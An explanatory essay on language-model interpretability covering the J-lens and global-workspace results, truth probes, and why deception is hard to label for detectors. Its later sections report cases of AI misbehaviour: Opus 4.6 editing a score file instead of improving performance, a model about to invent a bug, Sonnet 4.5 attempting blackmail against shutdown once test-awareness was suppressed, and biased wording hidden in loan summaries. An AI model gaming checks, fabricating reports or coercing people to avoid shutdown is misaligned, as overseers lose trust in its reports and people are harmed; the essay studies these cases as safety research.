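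GPT-4o's utility for a car has to be inferred from its choices. Complete and transitive choices among a finite list of outcomes always fit some utility function, whatever produces them. For example, a utility function could predict every choice of a program that always picked the alphabetically first option. Translating the outcomes would expose this program, because their alphabetical order would change. But a program that ranked outcomes by how favourably people usually write about them could pass the translation test. Neither program would have to store a utility function and maximize it.

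Choices alone also can't rule out a reversed utility paired with a reversed planner. A fitted utility can still be a useful summary, and researchers can test it on new pairs, new formats and actions with real consequences. They can't use an ordinary interface to test whether something inside the model plays the role of that utility, because that requires changing the model's activations.

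## Measurements inside large language models

Developers can read and change the activations of their own language models. Anyone with enough computing power can do the same with an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights. For closed models such as Claude, outsiders depend on what the developer reports.

Full, white-box access to a large language model lets a researcher read every weight and activation, but the researcher still has to find out by experiment what those numbers represent. Even the developer has no list of what each activation means, because its engineers chose the model's architecture but training set the weights.

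### Directions that lead to words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, took their names from the model's own vocabulary. They worked at Anthropic, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures what happens if someone nudges the activations at one layer. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and changes how likely the model is to output each word, either immediately or later. In a single text, a nudge might favour "spider" for reasons peculiar to that text, so the researchers averaged over a thousand texts:

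$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Here h_{ℓ,t} is the list of activations at layer ℓ and token t, and h_{final,t′} is the last layer's list at the same token or a later one. The fraction is a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each activation in the first list on each activation in the second. Multiplying J_ℓ by the weights that turn the last layer's activations into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary, called its J-lens vector. If the activations have a large component along the vector for "spider", the model is disposed to output "spider" at some point, though it may never do so.

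An older method, the logit lens, applies the final weights directly to earlier layers, as if every layer used the same coordinates. It agrees with the J-lens near the end of the network. In earlier layers, the logit lens often gives nonsense where the J-lens still gives relevant words, although neither works well in roughly the first third of the network.

The vocabulary has more tokens than the activations have dimensions, so there are many ways to split an activation into J-lens vectors. With the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), for example, the activation (1, 1) could be the third vector alone or the sum of the other two. Gurnee and colleagues make a simplicity assumption and choose descriptions that use few vectors, typically no more than 25, though they admit that the exact limit is somewhat arbitrary. They call the part of the activation captured this way the J-space component. It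 accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the activations.

### Swapping an unspoken concept

When Sonnet 4.5 completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it answers 8. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the J-lens readout for the middle layers. To test whether the model used it, the researchers exchanged it for "ant" by computing

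$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c).$$

The two columns of V are the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", c contains the amount of each in the activation h, and σ swaps the two amounts. The rest of h stays the same. After this swap, the model answered 6.

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test on 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step. The swap produced the answer matching the new concept in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

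Swaps of the intermediate concept, such as "spider", typically took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swaps of the answer itself, such as "8". This suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the number of legs. If the concept swap had changed the answer directly, because the vector for "spider" already contained some of the vector for "8", both kinds of swap should have taken effect at the same depth.

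Anthropic invited outside researchers, including Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), to comment in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, also commented. He reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, so they don't depend on Anthropic's models or staff. For some of his prompts, though, swapping the intermediate concept was about as effective as swapping the answer. The evidence for two separate steps is therefore stronger on average across questions than for any single question.

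The rest of the activation might carry the same concept in another form. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each intermediate concept without the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept. They then split each one into its J-space component, which held 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, and the remainder. Across 90 questions, swapping the J-space component changed the answer as predicted 61 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the much larger remainder. When the researchers swapped the remainder while holding the concept's J-space values fixed, so that the remainder couldn't influence them, the answer changed as predicted 6 per cent of the time.

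A model can also use a single vector for several purposes. Replacing the vector for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It failed most often for number words, which were only weakly present in the readout. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the J-lens has the wrong directions for them.

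### Information that is present but not used

In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish that never named the language. Gurnee and colleagues gave it four kinds of task and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations for the question:

| Task | Result of the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the language | "Spanish" became "French" |
| Answer a question that depends on the language | A famous author changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, and "Hola" became "Bonjour" |
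| Continue the passage | The model still wrote fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | The model still noticed an inserted French sentence |

The same pattern appeared across eight passages. The language's name appeared in the readout about equally often in all four tasks, so a probe for it would have succeeded in each. However, only the first two tasks depended on the representation the probe would have detected. The researchers didn't alter the activations for the passage itself, and those activations could have guided the other two tasks directly.

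Sometimes information enters the J-space only when a task calls for it. To continue a text with fixed line lengths, a model must track how many characters it has written. While Sonnet 4.5 was doing this, no numbers appeared in the readout. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, they did, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed the model's answer from 46 to 65. When the researchers asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S. The swap did not affect where the model broke its lines. An observer who searched only the J-space would have missed the count the model uses when it writes.

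A sign of a preference can also appear without changing what the model does. When the researchers made a model begin its answer by choosing an option it disfavoured, the word "BUT" appeared in the readout, yet the model didn't go on to argue for the option it preferred. This suggests that something in the model registered the conflict, but the readout alone doesn't establish that whatever registered it normally determines the model's choices. Testing that would require changing the representation and seeing whether the model's choices changed too, including in formats that let it decline to choose.

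### The comparison with a global workspace

According to global workspace theory, the brain consists of many specialized processes that run in parallel without our awareness. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a limited-capacity workspace that all these processes can read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of someone who can describe a plan to go shopping but not the brain activity that adjusts their posture.

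The swaps support the comparison because the same small set of representations affects both what the model reports and how it reasons. To test the importance of these representations more broadly, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token, except those for words the model was about to say, across a range of layers. With the widest range, the model's score on questions with an unspoken step fell to nearly zero, while its scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification hardly changed. Its performance in mathematics fell less when it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

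The J-space also has limited capacity. About 25 vectors are active at once, but many of them represent related things. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read appeared in the readout at any time, and only one or two in any single layer.

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, call the discovery a landmark but describe several differences from the brain. The brain's workspace sustains information through loops of activity, whereas a language model processes each token in a single pass from first layer to last. They also wanted evidence of ignition, the sudden, all-or-none entry of information into the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model blends of two country names. In early layers the activations reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about 38 per cent of the way through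 the network they settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as evidence of a capacity-limited system, though they say it is still unclear whether its limits resemble the brain's.

Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, researchers on AI consciousness who contributed to the same commentary, split the claim into three. They find strong evidence that some representations are privileged, meaning the model can report and reason with them. They are less sure that these form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. The strongest claim is that the stream is a workspace of the kind the theory describes. That would also require specialized modules for the stream to connect, and Gurnee and colleagues say they haven't shown that such modules exist.

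Butlin and colleagues' doubt about a unified stream is reasonable because the J-lens selects directions that affect the model's later output. We would expect such directions to have unusually wide effects even if each worked by a different mechanism. There is some evidence of a shared mechanism. When Gurnee and colleagues disabled the 1 per cent of attention heads that best relayed J-space content from token to token, the rate at which the model reported an injected concept fell from 54 to 9 per cent. Disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers didn't lower the rate. Butlin and colleagues still find this evidence inconclusive, since the heads were selected by their average performance and might each relay only part of the J-space.

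Nanda is convinced that models have some working memory for intermediate results, but he thinks the J-space only approximates it. For example, many concepts have no single token, so the J-lens will miss some of them. He expects the J-lens to be useful for suggesting hypotheses, but to produce many false alarms. None of the commentators takes the results as proof of subjective experience, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on it. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, adds that the results don't prove the absence of experience either.

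If the comparison holds, the division is between functions rather than separate parts. The J-space has no neurons of its own, because the same numbers encode both its contents and everything else.

### What a truth probe measures

The J-lens attaches words to activations, but a word doesn't show the model's attitude to what the word names. "Fake" appeared in the readout when Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results, where it seems to have been a judgement about the text. It also appeared when Opus 4.6 had failed to find a software bug and was about to invent one, where it seems to have been part of a plan. The researchers had to use context to distinguish the two cases.

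Truth probes are an attempt to read one attitude directly, by finding out which statements a model takes to be true. To train one, a researcher collects statements, labels each as true or false, and records the model's activations h as it finishes reading each one. The researcher then adjusts a list of weights w and a number b until

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. The last step is to test the probe on statements about other subjects.

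A probe that separates true statements from false ones might be tracking something other than the model's beliefs, such as how common a claim is. A probe that tracked this would do well on statements like "Paris is in France", which is both true and often written, but fail on popular myths, such as the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The labels also record what the researcher believes, so if the model is wrong about something, a probe that always gave the correct answer would misreport the model's belief.

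Some philosophers think a belief needs an internal representation, as Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) note in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They instead adopt Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, on which a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. Their example of how this can work without a representation is a chess program that often makes discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way to reveal a threat from another. An opponent can usefully expect these attacks even if the program finds each one by searching through moves and has no internal feature for "discovered attack". A probe might then find nothing consistent to read.

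Smith and colleagues discuss several kinds of evidence that a model holds a belief. The model should answer consistently when someone rephrases the question. Ideally, the belief should also persist when the context changes and affect what the model does as well as what it says.

The experiment with the Spanish passage meets these standards only in part, so the representation it changed plays only part of the role of a belief. Before the swap, the model named the language correctly and gave matching answers about authors and greetings. After the swap, all these answers changed together to fit French, so the representation affected more than one kind of answer. But the model continued to write in Spanish, so neither a belief that the passage is French nor a belief that it is Spanish would predict both its answers and its writing. The experiment also changed the representation only within single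 prompts, so it doesn't show whether such a belief would persist in a different context.

### Why deception is hard to label

A deception detector is a method, often a probe, for telling when a model is being deceptive. To test one, researchers need examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody yet has the right examples. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. To identify it, a researcher has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do, because a model that says something false might be mistaken.

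Some deceptive behaviour may be just a reflex. Smith and colleagues compare it to a dog that whines at the door to be let out, and then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe that it needs the toilet, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, the second explanation seems more likely. A language model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably also acting on reflex. Another case is harder to interpret. Researchers trained a model to summarize loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities but penalizing any mention of nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. The model could have been planning to hide its reasons or could have learned a habit of wording.

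Role-play causes a different problem. In one test from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a Secret Service agent who guards a facility under the White House and must tell the President whether the documents there are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false answer, but it also described how the agent stood and where he looked, as if it were writing a story. An author who invents a lying character isn't trying to deceive the reader. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who had most likely written prompts like these, it often guessed an AI researcher or engineer.

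A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini a system prompt saying that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, even when told to stop role-playing, an instruction that almost always ended the MASK role-plays. They conclude that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, so its false claim was honest.

### Several ascriptions that fit

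The intentional stance connects beliefs, desires and actions, so if we know two of them, we can often work out the third. With an animal, we can usually guess its desires, such as food or safety, and infer its beliefs from what it does. With a language model, we often know neither its beliefs nor its desires, and in a plain conversation its only actions are statements. If it contradicts itself, it may not be clear which statement expresses its belief.

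Gemini's claim to be Qwen shows how several ascriptions can fit the same answer:

- it believes that it is Qwen and wants to be honest;
- it believes that it is Gemini and wants to follow the system prompt;
- it believes that it is Gemini and wants to mislead the user.

Smith and colleagues argue against the second explanation because Gemini did drop the identity when the system prompt had told it to "pretend" to be Qwen. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because one of their prompts also told the model how to answer users who asked about its background. A model that was only following instructions might treat that one as a standing rule, but treat "pretend" as a game that the user could end.

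Even when we know roughly what someone believes, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. Smith and colleagues give the example of a person who says they left their keycard at home. The person might believe it is in the bedroom, in a coat pocket, or just on some flat surface, and all of these fit what they say and do at the office. Smith and colleagues doubt there is always a deeper fact about which of these the person believes. We therefore can't expect a detector to recover beliefs in unlimited detail. It would be enough to distinguish beliefs that lead to different actions in the situations that matter.

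### Better examples of deception

To detect statements that a model knows to be false, researchers have to know what the model believes, even if they ignore why it made the statements. Some models write out their reasoning before answering, so researchers could instead label an answer deceptive if that reasoning includes a stated intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues think this works for current models, but it would count any deception as honest if the intention was unstated. Researchers could also train a chosen belief into a model, but they would still have to check that the model had adopted it. Smith and colleagues cite Slocum and colleagues (2025), who found that training on invented documents implants some beliefs but fails to implant others, especially implausible ones.

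Smith and colleagues propose a way to test a lie detector without labelling individual lies. Two equally skilled models play a game in which lying sometimes helps, and only one of them has the detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the time, the detector is useful. The game needs careful design, because in some games the players' roles reveal who has a reason to lie, and a detector could succeed by recognizing the role. Smith and colleagues also recommend studying how beliefs persist across contexts and looking for deception in realistic tasks where a model acts as well as talks.

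The 2026 study by Gurnee and colleagues contains examples of this last kind, though it wasn't designed to test deception detectors. During a pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, a tester asked the model to improve a system's performance score. The model instead edited the file that contained the score. While the model typed the false figures, the J-lens readout included "manipulation" and, at other points, "realistic". The edit is firmer evidence of deception than a false line in a role-play, because the model did something that contradicted the task. But it could still have thought that the situation was a test and that nobody would be misled.

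Gurnee and colleagues examined that possibility in a different scenario, in which Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but it wrote that the situation was a test in 71 per cent of them. Its restraint could have come from a preference against blackmail or from a belief that the scenario wasn't real. When the researchers removed the J-lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the model mentioned a test in only 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. In most of the other runs it still refused, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

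The model's suspicion that it was being tested seems to have been one reason for its restraint, but not the only one. The removed vectors also included those for more general words, such as "experiment" and "simulation", so removing them may have affected more than this suspicion.
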